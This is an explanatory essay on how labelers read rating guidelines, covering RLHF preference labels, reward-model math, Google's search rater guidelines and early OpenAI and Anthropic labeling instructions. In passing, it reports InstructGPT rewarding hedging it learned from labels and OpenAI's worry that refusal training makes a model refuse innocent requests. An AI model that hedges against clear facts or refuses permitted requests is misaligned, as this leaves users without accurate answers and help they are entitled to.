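# How human labelers read written guidelines, and what changed when AI judges replaced them

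## How does a written guideline become a label, and a label become model behavior?

Companies that run search engines or build chat models pay people to judge their systems' output. These labelers (called "raters" at search companies and "annotators" in many research papers) work from a guideline, a written text that explains how to rate a search result or a chatbot's answer. Search companies developed the practice first, to measure the quality of their results. Around 2019, AI developers began to train language models on similar judgments, called preference labels, which record that a judge found one output better than another for the same prompt. More recently, these developers have given part of the work to AI judges, language models that receive a guideline and rate or compare outputs in place of a human labeler.

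No guideline settles every case in advance, so whoever applies one has to interpret it. A model trained on the resulting labels learns the labelers' interpretation along with the written rules. A comparison of human and AI judges therefore has to establish how far each one's interpretation departs from what the guideline's writers meant, and how later stages of training affect that difference.

### One question's path through training

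Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference labels important. It trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample questions is what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose this question enters the pipeline with two candidate answers. Answer A is that the pumpkin bursts. Answer B lists the size, weight and density of the cannonball and concludes that nobody can predict the outcome.

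OpenAI told its labelers, among other things, to reward epistemic humility, meaning candor about the limits of one's knowledge. A labeler consults this guideline, decides that answer B looks humble, and picks it. The resulting preference label contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the labeler's reason. In practice, OpenAI had each labeler rank four to nine answers at a time to collect labels faster. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

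Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. OpenAI built its reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, changing the last layer to output a number instead of a next word. In the last stage, the chat model answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training shifts the chat model toward answers that score well.

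InstructGPT did answer the pumpkin question much as in B, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the guideline required labelers to reward humility, so they tended to reward hedging, and the reward model learned to do the same. They called for more study of how different instructions change the labels and the model.

An AI judge takes the human labeler's place in this sequence. It receives the guideline and the candidate answers as a prompt and returns a choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this general practice, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and a variant called constitutional AI, in which people choose a set of principles and a language model applies them. The later stages can stay the same. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train the chat model directly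 on the preference labels, but this method, called direct preference optimization, depends on the labels just as much.

### What the loss does with disagreement

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the InstructGPT team after them fitted the reward model r by minimizing, on average over all the labels, the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

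The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, σ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. When the reward model gets the order badly wrong, the loss is large. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers A to B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, because only the differences between scores matter.

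Now suppose 73% of labelers prefer A to B, and let d be the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is −0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.73. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.73, so the fitted gap is the log odds of the vote, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A 51% majority would give a gap of 0.04 and a 90% majority a gap of 2.2.

This calculation doesn't account for why 27% of the votes went to B. Different causes could produce the same 73–27 vote and the same gap of 1.0. Every labeler might prefer A but click at random 54% of the time. Or 27% of the labelers might read the guideline differently and always choose B. Or 46% might prefer A while the other 54% see no difference and toss a coin because the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way labels cannot distinguish such cases,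 however many labels a developer collects.

Showing the same labeler the same pair twice can help explain a split vote. Suppose the vote is 73% to 27%. If labelers click randomly at those rates, one labeler's two answers differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), as often as the answers of two different people. If labelers instead hold two fixed readings, the same person never switches, while two different people still differ 39% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often two people differ and how often one person switches measures the persistent part of the disagreement, and that an option to abstain reveals forced choices. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and the calculation assumes that a labeler's second answer is independent of the first, which fails if the labeler remembers the pair. The method also can't determine whether a consistent minority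 is misreading a sentence or holds different values, and the researchers say that persistent disagreement need not be meaningful pluralism.

InstructGPT's data would not have supported even the simpler test, because most comparisons had only one labeler, to limit costs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related limit: identifying the types of labeler in a pool requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise labels. OpenAI's labelers produced such rankings, but the loss broke them into pairs.

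Across many pairs, however, the cause of disagreement matters. Random clicks are unrelated to the answers' content, so they shrink the gaps between scores without favoring any kind of answer. If labelers habitually choose the longer answer, length becomes part of the score, because the reward model can detect it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator or feedback system uses, which may differ from those the guideline's writers intended.

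*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement between labelers into noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes or an unclear guideline, and signal, which comes from labelers' beliefs and experience. An earlier paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), examined two datasets that kept several labels for each pair of answers. It linked more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as the length of an answer, its complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the answers, which labelers can miss or weigh differently, figured in 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because three of the researchers assigned causes to just 50 fresh cases from each dataset and agreed with one another only moderately.

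Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models scored contested pairs much as they scored pairs on which labelers agreed, though in principle a divided vote should produce a smaller gap in scores than a unanimous one. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which turns a 73–27 split into 100–0 before training starts. But the result was similar whether the models were trained on these majority labels or on every individual label.

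### From a score gap to an answer

The score gap alone does not determine how often the chat model gives each answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a 51–49 vote that the reward model captures perfectly. The score gap is tiny, but a chat model that only maximizes the reward model's score gives the majority's answer every time.

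Developers normally restrain the maximization with a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its behavior before reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty preserves some variety and keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. If the penalty has weight β and the reward gap between A and B is d, the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(d/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, a gap of 1.0 yields A in 73% of answers, matching the vote. With β at 0.1, the same gap yields odds of more than 20,000 to 1.

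Xiao and colleagues call the extreme result preference collapse. Under the standard objective with a weak penalty, users would hardly ever see answer B, whatever reason the 27% had for choosing it. They also point out that a starting model with lopsided odds passes its bias to the trained model through the penalty, even when the reward model is perfect. A different penalty they designed reduced the mismatch between model and reward by 29% and 41% in two small models of the time.

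### Agreement rates and chance

The usual check on labels is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. For InstructGPT's training labelers, it was about 73%. This differs from the share of labelers who prefer a given response. If 73% of labelers prefer response A, two labelers drawn at random agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For two labelers to agree 73% of the time on every pair of responses, the vote would have to be about 84 to 16.

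Some agreement is luck. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With balanced two-way choices, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. If two judges each call 80% of answers harmless, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 73% gives a kappa of only 0.16. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were possible and how often each was used.

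Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, because labelers can agree with one another and share the same mistake. Coyne makes the more basic objection that whether a developer should want labelers to agree at all depends on what the labelers are there to do.

### Three roles for a labeler

In the role Coyne calls extension, labelers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so they should answer as the designers would. It then makes sense to test labelers against the designers' answers, drop labelers who diverge too often, and treat disagreement as noise. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

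Labelers in the evidence role tell the designers something the designers do not know. It may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's attitude, such as whether people find a joke offensive. The designers need competent labelers to establish facts, and agreement among them is a good sign. To learn a community's attitudes, they need a representative sample, which should disagree if the community is divided. Coyne's main example is Anthropic's 2022 assistant project, whose researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

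Authority is the most demanding of the roles. In this role, a random or representative group of labelers is entitled to decide how the system should behave, somewhat as a small legislature would, and its decisions are binding because of who made them. Coyne finds this idea in "jury learning", a 2022 proposal in which a developer chooses which groups' labels determine a classifier's output, and in what proportion.

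A label that departs from the designers' intent is clearly a failure only under extension, where that intent is the standard. There, the designers can overrule the labeler and lose nothing by it. A pharmacist who gives evidence about a dose and contradicts an outdated guideline has given the designers exactly what they needed. The pharmacist's label is wrong if it is false. Labelers with authority to settle what counts as harmful do not make an error just because the designers dislike their decision, though Coyne says their view must still be a reasonable view of harmfulness and not of something else. Carelessness is a fault in every role, though for different reasons.

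Real projects seldom keep the roles separate. OpenAI asked its labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a labeler could take this as a request for company policy, a personal view or a community's standards. He suggests that such vagueness partly explains low agreement among labelers. This is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it and calls for experiments on how instructions affect labelers. One role can also include another. If designers want labelers to report what a community finds offensive, a labeler who reports a private opinion has departed from the designers' intent.

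### Five kinds of interpretive failure

An interpretive failure is a label that departs from what the guideline's writers meant because of how someone read or applied the text. Since the standard is the writers' intent, this definition fits the extension role best. Suppose a guideline for rating health answers reads, "Accuracy matters most, then clarity. Look up every dose." A labeler can go wrong with it in at least five ways.

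| Kind of failure | What the labeler does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Supplies a personal assumption where the guideline is silent | Assumes that an answer ending in "see a doctor" is always better, though no rule covers it |
| Misweighting | Trades criteria off against each other differently from the guideline | Notices an error in the clearer answer and prefers that answer anyway |
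| Surface proxy | Uses a visible feature, such as length or a confident tone, in place of the named criterion | Takes the longer answer to be the more accurate one |
| Skipped check | Leaves out a verification that the guideline requires | Accepts a dose without looking it up |
| Inconsistent reading | Applies the same text differently from other labelers, or differently over time | Counts a rounded dose as accurate on Monday and as an error on Friday |

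These problems can occur together. For example, a labeler who doesn't check a dose may decide by length instead. Some are harder for a developer to notice than others. Inconsistent reading shows up when labelers disagree with each other, or when one labeler gives the same item different labels. When all labelers rely on the same surface proxy, they still agree often, and a developer can find the problem only by comparing their labels with the facts or with the guideline writers' own labels.

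The labels that rewarded hedging were failures of this sort if OpenAI's researchers wanted humility only where the facts are uncertain, because labelers who rewarded every hedge were then using a surface proxy. If the labelers applied the instruction as the researchers intended, the guideline was at fault, and a more faithful reader, human or AI, would have produced the same labels.

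## What did search engines ask their quality raters to judge?

Google publishes its guidelines on what search raters should judge. The September 11, 2025 edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on the search-marketing blog TheGuideX, described it as still current in April 2026. Google once kept the guidelines confidential, but copies leaked so often that the company decided to release them, according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

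Google already had more than 10,000 raters when its public liaison for Search described their work in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020). Raters study the guideline and take a test on it before they can rate anything. Much of the guideline consists of worked examples, which typically give a query, the searcher's likely intent, a picture of a result, a rating and a short explanation. A change log at the end lists the revisions of the past two years.

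### Two scales

Raters use two main scales. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its own purpose, regardless of the query. Needs Met measures how well a result serves people who typed a particular query.

The Page Quality scale runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half steps between them. Google has raters first work out what the page is for and rate it Lowest if the purpose is harmful or deceptive. A page also gets Lowest if it is harmful in other ways, untrustworthy or spammy. If the page passes these checks, the rater then considers how well it does its job, based on the effort, originality and skill behind it and, for informational pages, its accuracy. A humor page and an encyclopedia page can both earn Highest. Standards are stricter for what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as medical advice or the date of an election, where an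 error could do serious harm.

The fixed order guards against misweighting, because a rater can't let an author's credentials make up for a harmful page. Google also tries to keep raters from skipping checks or relying on surface proxies. Raters must research the site's reputation on every Page Quality task, using sources the site doesn't control, and on a store's page they should test the cart by adding a product. One frequently asked question in the guidelines is whether raters are just rewarding pages that "look" good, and Google answers that the aim is the exact opposite. Another is a complaint that the steps take a long time, to which Google replies that raters get faster with practice.

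The same result can get very different ratings on different scales. For the query "how many octaves on a guitar", Google shows a result that gives the number of octaves on a piano. The page is a good one about pianos and deserves a Page Quality rating between Medium and High, but it fails to answer the query.

### Judging on behalf of other people

Google tells raters to leave their own opinions, preferences, religion and politics out of their ratings and to represent people in their locale, meaning the language and region of the task. The May 2019 edition of Google's *General Guidelines* titled this rule "Raters Must Represent the User". By December, Google had changed the title to "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". Under the current text, even a rater who reads Chinese must flag a Chinese page as foreign if most people in the locale can't read it.

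A search rater therefore has two of the roles that Coyne distinguishes. The rater extends the judgment of Google's designers when deciding what counts as spam. When estimating what people in Texas mean by a query, the rater gives evidence about a population they may know better than Google does. The guideline can settle a dispute over spam but not one over what Texans want, so two raters who apply it faithfully may still differ.

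Google also leaves some gaps in its guideline deliberately. Raters who truly believe a page is of high or low quality should rate it that way, even if the guideline doesn't mention their reason, and explain why in a comment. Going beyond the text in this way isn't in itself a misreading. On the Page Quality scale, a rater undecided between two ratings gives the lower one, and a rater undecided among three gives the middle one. This rule saves time and makes ratings more uniform, but it hides raters' doubt, because a Low may come from a rater who was sure or from one who couldn't decide between Low and Medium.

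Raters can decline tasks they don't understand, but this helps only when they notice that they don't understand. Google acknowledges that most raters struggle with some tasks, and gives the programming query "python pandas index like matrix" as an example that may require specialized knowledge.

### One query on the Needs Met scale

One of Google's sample queries is "djokovic fastest serve speed", about the tennis player Novak Djokovic. The table below condenses the definitions in the September 2025 edition. The example for Slightly Meets is from Google, and the others are invented to fit the definitions.

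| Rating | Definition | Result for this query |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query clearly seeks one specific result, and this result would completely satisfy all or almost all users | A box on the results page with the correct speed, from a trustworthy source |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query | An accurate article about his serve that gives the speed among much else |
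| Moderately Meets | Helpful for a reasonable reading | An accurate page that gives the speed in a table that is harder to follow |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one | A page with related information and only an approximate figure, "over 200 km/h" |
| Fails to Meet | Completely fails to meet the needs of all or almost all users | A page about another player's serve, or one with the wrong speed |

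The rater must check that the speed is correct before giving Fully Meets. The definitions of the next two ratings differ only in the word "very", and Google relies on descriptions and examples to show how much help each rating requires.

Two careful raters could disagree about the page with the approximate figure. In the section that defines Slightly Meets, Google tells raters to give Fails to Meet instead if the user wants a specific piece of information and the result doesn't provide it. In explaining the Djokovic example, Google states that the user wants a single, specific fact and that the page doesn't directly provide it, so a rater who follows the rule would choose Fails to Meet. Yet Google lists the page as an example of Slightly Meets, apparently because "over 200 km/h" is a partial answer.

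Other examples don't settle the matter. For a query about the length of the film *Oppenheimer*, Google shows a page on which an actor guesses that it is almost three hours, and this page fails. A reader could reconcile the two cases by arguing that the actor sounds unsure while the tennis page gives a definite lower bound. But the reader has to supply that distinction, and another rater might reasonably regard both as rough answers to exact questions. If the tennis example shows what Google's writers meant, the rater who chose Fails to Meet followed one of their sentences but not their intent.

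Disputes also arise when a query has several meanings. Google sorts these into dominant, common, reasonable minor, unlikely minor and "no chance" interpretations. For "hot dog", an obscure 1984 film of that name is an unlikely minor interpretation, so a good page about it gets Slightly Meets. An overheated pet is a "no chance" interpretation, so a page about one gets Fails to Meet. Google separates the last two categories by how many people have the meaning in mind, which it describes only in words, as "very few users" for unlikely minor interpretations and "almost no user" for "no chance" ones. Google itself hedges about a page on the Turkish city of Batman, shown to someone in California who searched for "batman". It calls the interpretation extremely unlikely and "potentially" one with no chance, and rates the page Fails to Meet.

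Google sometimes accepts more than one rating for the same result. For the query "1600 pennsylvania ave washington dc", it accepts a range of ratings for a map of the White House, because the map would fully satisfy some users, while others would want photographs or a description. Raters who differ within that range haven't made an error.

### Comparing two versions of the search engine

Google uses these ratings to decide whether a change improves its search engine. In the side-by-side test Sullivan describes, Google samples perhaps a few hundred queries and shows a group of raters two pages of results for each, one from the current search engine and one from the version with the change. The raters judge every result on both pages. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider whether the instructions are easy to follow, then look online for the author's cooking credentials or for reviews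 of other recipes on the site.

In 2019, Google ran 62,937 side-by-side experiments with raters and more than 383,605 search quality tests. It also ran over 17,000 live experiments, in which it gave a small share of real users a new feature and measured, for example, whether they clicked on it. Google made about 3,600 changes to the search engine that year.

As with preference labels, random mistakes largely cancel out over several hundred queries, but errors do not cancel out when raters rely on the same surface feature. If most raters take a polished design as a sign of reliability, the test favors whichever version returns more polished pages. A live experiment may not reveal the problem, since users can click on a polished page for the same reason.

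Because raters in side-by-side search tests grade each result on a scale, Google can also see when both versions answered a query badly, which a preference label would not show.

### Do ratings affect ranking?

Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update* (2023) repeats the company's standard statement that ratings don't directly influence ranking. This could mean that nobody moves a page up or down because of its rating, or that ratings play no part in building the system that ranks pages.

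Google's guideline supports only the narrower meaning. Google tells raters that no single rating can change a page's position in search results, and that rating every page on the web would be impossible. But it says ratings also help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results. The same sentence appears in the March 2024 edition of Google's *General Guidelines* (2024).

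The U.S. Department of Justice released notes on Google's ranking signals, the measurements that help determine a page's rank, as an exhibit in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's search business. According to the notes, Google produces most signals by fitting a formula to relevant data, a method called regression. The notes list page content, user clicks and "label data from human raters" as examples of the data. This is good evidence that Google uses ratings to build ranking signals, but since the statement covers most signals as a group, it doesn't establish which of them use ratings or how heavily.

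There is more specific evidence about RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that helps to retrieve and rank pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on remedies in the case in its September 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). According to Search Engine Roundtable's summary of the opinion, a version of the model called RankEmbed BERT uses 70 days of search logs and scores from human quality raters. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* lists the same two sources of data. These are trade-press summaries, and they don't match another exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice, which describes RankEmbed's training data as a sample from a single month of search data. The descriptions may refer to different versions of the model.

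Google's ranking models learn from search logs as well as rater scores, and none of this evidence separates the two contributions. Hobo's *How human quality raters are used*, a post on a search consultant's blog, therefore goes too far when it argues that rater scores define how Google's search engine learns to rank. The post is more persuasive when it grants that Google's statement is technically true for individual pages. If a rater gives a carrot cake recipe Highly Meets, the recipe's position doesn't change. But a model that learns from many thousands of such ratings may come to rank similar pages higher, including pages that no rater has seen. A reward model extends labelers' judgments to new chatbot answers in much the same way, so in both cases a shared misreading of the guideline can affect far more items than people rated.

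### How the guideline grew

Google has revised its guidelines to address problems with both search results and raters' judgments. In 2017, by its own account, it added more detailed examples of low-quality pages, including hoaxes, misleading information and offensive results that users hadn't asked for. It revised them in 2020 because raters found it hard to tell when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry was useful. In the current edition's section on this, a dictionary entry suits the query "obsequious" because many people want the definition. It doesn't suit "rainbow", because most people know what a rainbow is, or "cafeteria", because the user is probably looking for somewhere to eat.

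Some later changes made the text simpler. In November 2023, Google shortened the definitions on the Needs Met scale, removed outdated examples and added guidance on forums and short videos, but said that nothing fundamental had changed. Overall, the guidelines still grew longer, from more than 160 pages in 2020 to 170 in March 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* reported that they reached 181 pages in January 2025, when Google rewrote the sections on the worst pages to match its spam policies.

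Longer guidelines don't always leave raters with less to interpret. A new rule covers cases where raters previously had to guess, but they must also reconcile it with all the existing rules and examples. The Djokovic example shows that an illustration can conflict with a rule in the same section.

### Pages written by AI

The March 2024 edition had a short section on automatically generated content. By September 2025, Google had replaced it with broader instructions and added a definition of generative AI, which it describes as a helpful tool that people can misuse.

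Google's main instruction is to rate a page Lowest when nearly all of its main content is copied, paraphrased, AI-generated or reposted, and its creator put in hardly any work and offered visitors almost nothing new or useful. Such a page gets Lowest even if it credits its source. Google states that the use of AI tools alone doesn't determine the rating, and it gives artwork that someone made with AI and a great deal of effort as an example of high quality. But a site that uses invented profiles to present its AI-written articles as the work of human authors gets Lowest for that deception alone.

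A related rule covers what Google calls scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages that benefit the site's owner but add little or nothing for visitors. Raters should look at several pages of the site and give the Lowest rating if they strongly suspect it, even if they can't tell whether AI was involved.

These instructions ask raters to judge effort, which Google defines as the extent to which a human being actively worked to create satisfying content, but raters usually see only the finished page. Two raters may therefore disagree about a fluent, accurate but generic article on houseplants. One may conclude that software produced it in seconds and that it adds nothing to hundreds of similar articles. The other may find it clear and useful and rate it Medium. Both have considered the right criteria. But a rater who gives it Lowest only because it sounds like a chatbot is using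 style as a proxy for Google's criteria, which are effort, originality and added value.

The September 2025 revision of Google's guidelines added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. Some search raters therefore now also judge the output of language models, using a scale that Google devised for web pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that the new examples resemble the existing ones for older kinds of answer box. Google told Search Engine Land that the revision was minor, according to *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

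### What chat-model labeling has in common with search rating

Several features of chat-model labeling existed in search first. By 2019 Google had a large workforce applying one long rulebook, tested new raters, and ran side-by-side comparisons on a large scale. It also seems to have relied on other firms to hire and supervise at least some raters, since the guideline repeatedly refers them to their "employer/company" for matters such as browser requirements.

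These similarities don't prove that AI developers copied Google. Comparing two outputs is an obvious way to judge which is better, and any company that needs many consistent judgments is likely to write rules for them. Google's documents don't show that any chat developer took its guidelines, or its choice of labeling firm, from search.

The court record does point to a link between the products themselves. According to the exhibit on RankEmbed, Google's Gemini chatbot app uses a related retrieval system, FastSearch, to find material on which to base its answers. If Google trained that version of RankEmbed on rater scores, as press accounts of the opinion suggest it did for RankEmbed BERT, then how search raters read the guideline helps determine which sources the chatbot consults.

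## What did the instructions in early RLHF projects say?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published parts of the guidelines they had given their labelers. The published parts run to a few pages per project, far less than Google's guideline for search raters. They differ most in how they handle conflicts between two good qualities, such as when an answer is helpful but contains an error. Anthropic mostly avoided asking its labelers to resolve these conflicts, OpenAI first let them be worked out in practice and later wrote a rule, and DeepMind used a formula.

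### Two words and a page of examples

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Labelers chatted with the model, which offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

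Because of this split, labelers rarely had to weigh help against harm. Anthropic did that later, when it mixed the two sets of labels to train one reward model, and the proportions of the mix partly determined the trade-off. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, and small models were more sensitive to the proportions than large ones.

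Anthropic's labelers also had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests, because the helpfulness task linked to a page of advanced instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called a response of $317 "terrible", because the model couldn't know the price. It praised a response that admitted not knowing, recommended a search engine and guessed at a few hundred dollars. It considered a bare "I can't help" good, but less helpful. The page also told labelers to fact-check specific claims and to distrust web links, which the model often invented.

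Yet Bai and colleagues reported that they hadn't expected much fact-checking, and that labelers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Under the advanced instructions, a labeler who chose such a response had skipped a check. But the researchers evidently expected less than their instructions asked for, so someone judging the labels by the instructions alone would count more failures than the researchers did. Some labelers may not have read these instructions at all, since Anthropic linked to them instead of displaying them.

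Labelers who saw no real difference between two responses, or serious problems in both, were supposed to click a button near the middle of the scale. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its data, so labelers could in effect abstain.

### Six qualities in rough order

For their 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary: essence (whether it represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave more weight to those near the top of the list. They told labelers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality off against another, and that labelers would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

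The list puts clarity before accuracy. Suppose one summary reads smoothly but puts the writer's date on Sunday instead of Saturday, while another gets the day right in a clumsy sentence. The order favors the smooth summary, but only "generally speaking", and a labeler who thinks the day is crucial could treat it as part of the post's essence. The guideline gives no exact weights, so only the researchers' own choices could show that a labeler used the wrong ones.

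The same team wrote much more specific instructions for a different task, in which labelers scored single summaries from 1 to 7. Even a small statement that was not in the post limited a summary's accuracy score to 5, and a substantial one limited it to 4. This left no obvious use for a score of 6, and the researchers referred confused labelers to a list of frequently asked questions. The summary with the wrong day could get no more than 5 for accuracy, but it could still win a comparison. OpenAI trained its reward model on the comparisons, so the less specific instructions shaped the model.

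The list also left open how to weigh concision against coverage. OpenAI's trained models learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model trained only on human-written summaries. Labelers who chose longer summaries weren't necessarily mistaking length for quality, since a longer summary may well represent the post better. In a later project on summarizing books, OpenAI addressed this by telling labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and pick the summary that used its budget better.

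The meaning of "good summary" changed between tasks. When labelers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, OpenAI told them to care less about flowing sentences, because the human-written summaries had originally been bullet points.

### InstructGPT's trade-off rule

OpenAI's guideline for the final evaluations of InstructGPT went further and defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". Helpful outputs follow the user's intention and help with the task. Truthful outputs contain accurate information and don't mislead. Harmless outputs don't hurt people, property, institutions or the environment. Each definition comes with examples that cover cases labelers might otherwise find unclear. An output shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. This example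 discourages hedging like InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

OpenAI told labelers to rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one by default when the criteria conflicted. Labelers could rank the more helpful output higher if they judged that it was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and that the task didn't seem to be in a "high stakes domain".

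OpenAI's examples of helpfulness include clear language, a suitable length and an answer to the question the user meant to ask, but labelers have to decide how large an advantage on any of these makes an output "much more helpful". False information seldom helps a user with a task, so a labeler might mark an output down for the same error under both helpfulness and truthfulness. That labeler will find far fewer outputs that are much more helpful yet slightly false than a labeler who judges helpfulness as if every statement were correct.

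Labelers could judge "only slightly less truthful" by the number of errors, their size or their consequences. A recipe with one wrong figure out of twenty is mostly accurate, but if that figure is the oven temperature, the error could ruin the dish.

OpenAI gave loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice as examples of a "high stakes domain", followed by "etc." A question about the history of aspirin might qualify if the label depends on the topic, as the word "domain" suggests, but not if it depends on the kind of request, as "advice" suggests.

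When two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, OpenAI told labelers to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, defined as the people most affected by the task in the real world. These may not be the people who wrote the prompt. For example, if a landlord requests a letter to tenants, the tenants may be the end users. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had stopped asking labelers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful" because this required too much speculation about how people would use them, but the end-user test reintroduced some of that speculation.

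For borderline cases, labelers should consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help them with the task. Here they consult their own preferences, whereas before they applied OpenAI's priorities. In Coyne's terms, they move from extending the designers' judgment toward giving evidence about their own. The test also emphasizes help, which the default puts last, and encourages labelers to imagine themselves as the landlord who wants the letter rather than the tenant who receives it.

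### One pair, two labels

Suppose a tenant asks for an email requesting the return of a $900 deposit from a landlord, and mentions moving out on May 1. Output A is a polite, finished email that includes the amount and the date. It also says the law gives the landlord 14 days to pay, but the limit in the tenant's state is 30 days. Output B requests the deposit in two accurate sentences, with blanks for the amount and the date. Two labelers, Ana and Ben, look up the law and notice the mistake in A.

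| Part of the rule | Ana's reading | Ben's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is A much more helpful? | Yes. It is nearly ready to send, and B needs more work. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Is A only slightly less truthful? | Yes. It has one wrong number in an otherwise accurate email. | No. Its only claim about the law is false. |
| Is this a high stakes domain? | No. The tenant wants an email, not legal advice. | Yes. The email asserts a legal right in a dispute over money. |
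| Which would I rather get from a customer assistant? | A, because a full draft saves time. | B, because blanks are better than a false claim to a landlord. |
| Label | A | B |

Both labelers considered every clause, and both readings are defensible. The closing test doesn't show which reading is better, because each labeler can imagine a good assistant who shares their priorities.

The rule favors caution because Ana must accept all three conditions to reach A, and Ben can reach B by rejecting any one of them. If a labeler judged each condition to be met 70% of the time, independently of the others, the exception would apply in about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

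Whether Ana or Ben misinterpreted the instructions depends on which email OpenAI's researchers would have chosen, and the text doesn't determine that. A labeler who never looked up the law would probably also choose A, without noticing any conflict between being helpful and being truthful, and that label would be identical to Ana's in the data.

### Which guideline did InstructGPT follow?

OpenAI used the rule above to evaluate the finished models. When labelers were producing the training data, it had told them to put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Under those instructions, Ben should have chosen A. If he labeled the pair once for training and once for evaluation, and followed his instructions both times, he would give opposite labels. Someone who didn't know the instructions had changed might think he had read them inconsistently.

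The reward model learned from the training labels. So if InstructGPT gives a useful answer with a small error, the published evaluation rule doesn't establish that labelers misweighted the criteria, because they may have been following OpenAI's instructions at the time. A fair comparison requires the version of the guidelines in force when labelers made the training labels. OpenAI also made smaller revisions during the project, for instance when labelers found the instructions confusing, so the InstructGPT guidelines were a series of texts.

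The change of priorities makes one of OpenAI's headline results harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often on tasks where it should have used only the text in the prompt, so putting helpfulness first in training evidently didn't make the model less truthful than GPT-3. But GPT-3, which lacked this training, was a weak baseline, and a large win over it reveals little about close calls like the deposit email. OpenAI was still exploring how to put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests, and worried that the model would then refuse innocent ones too.

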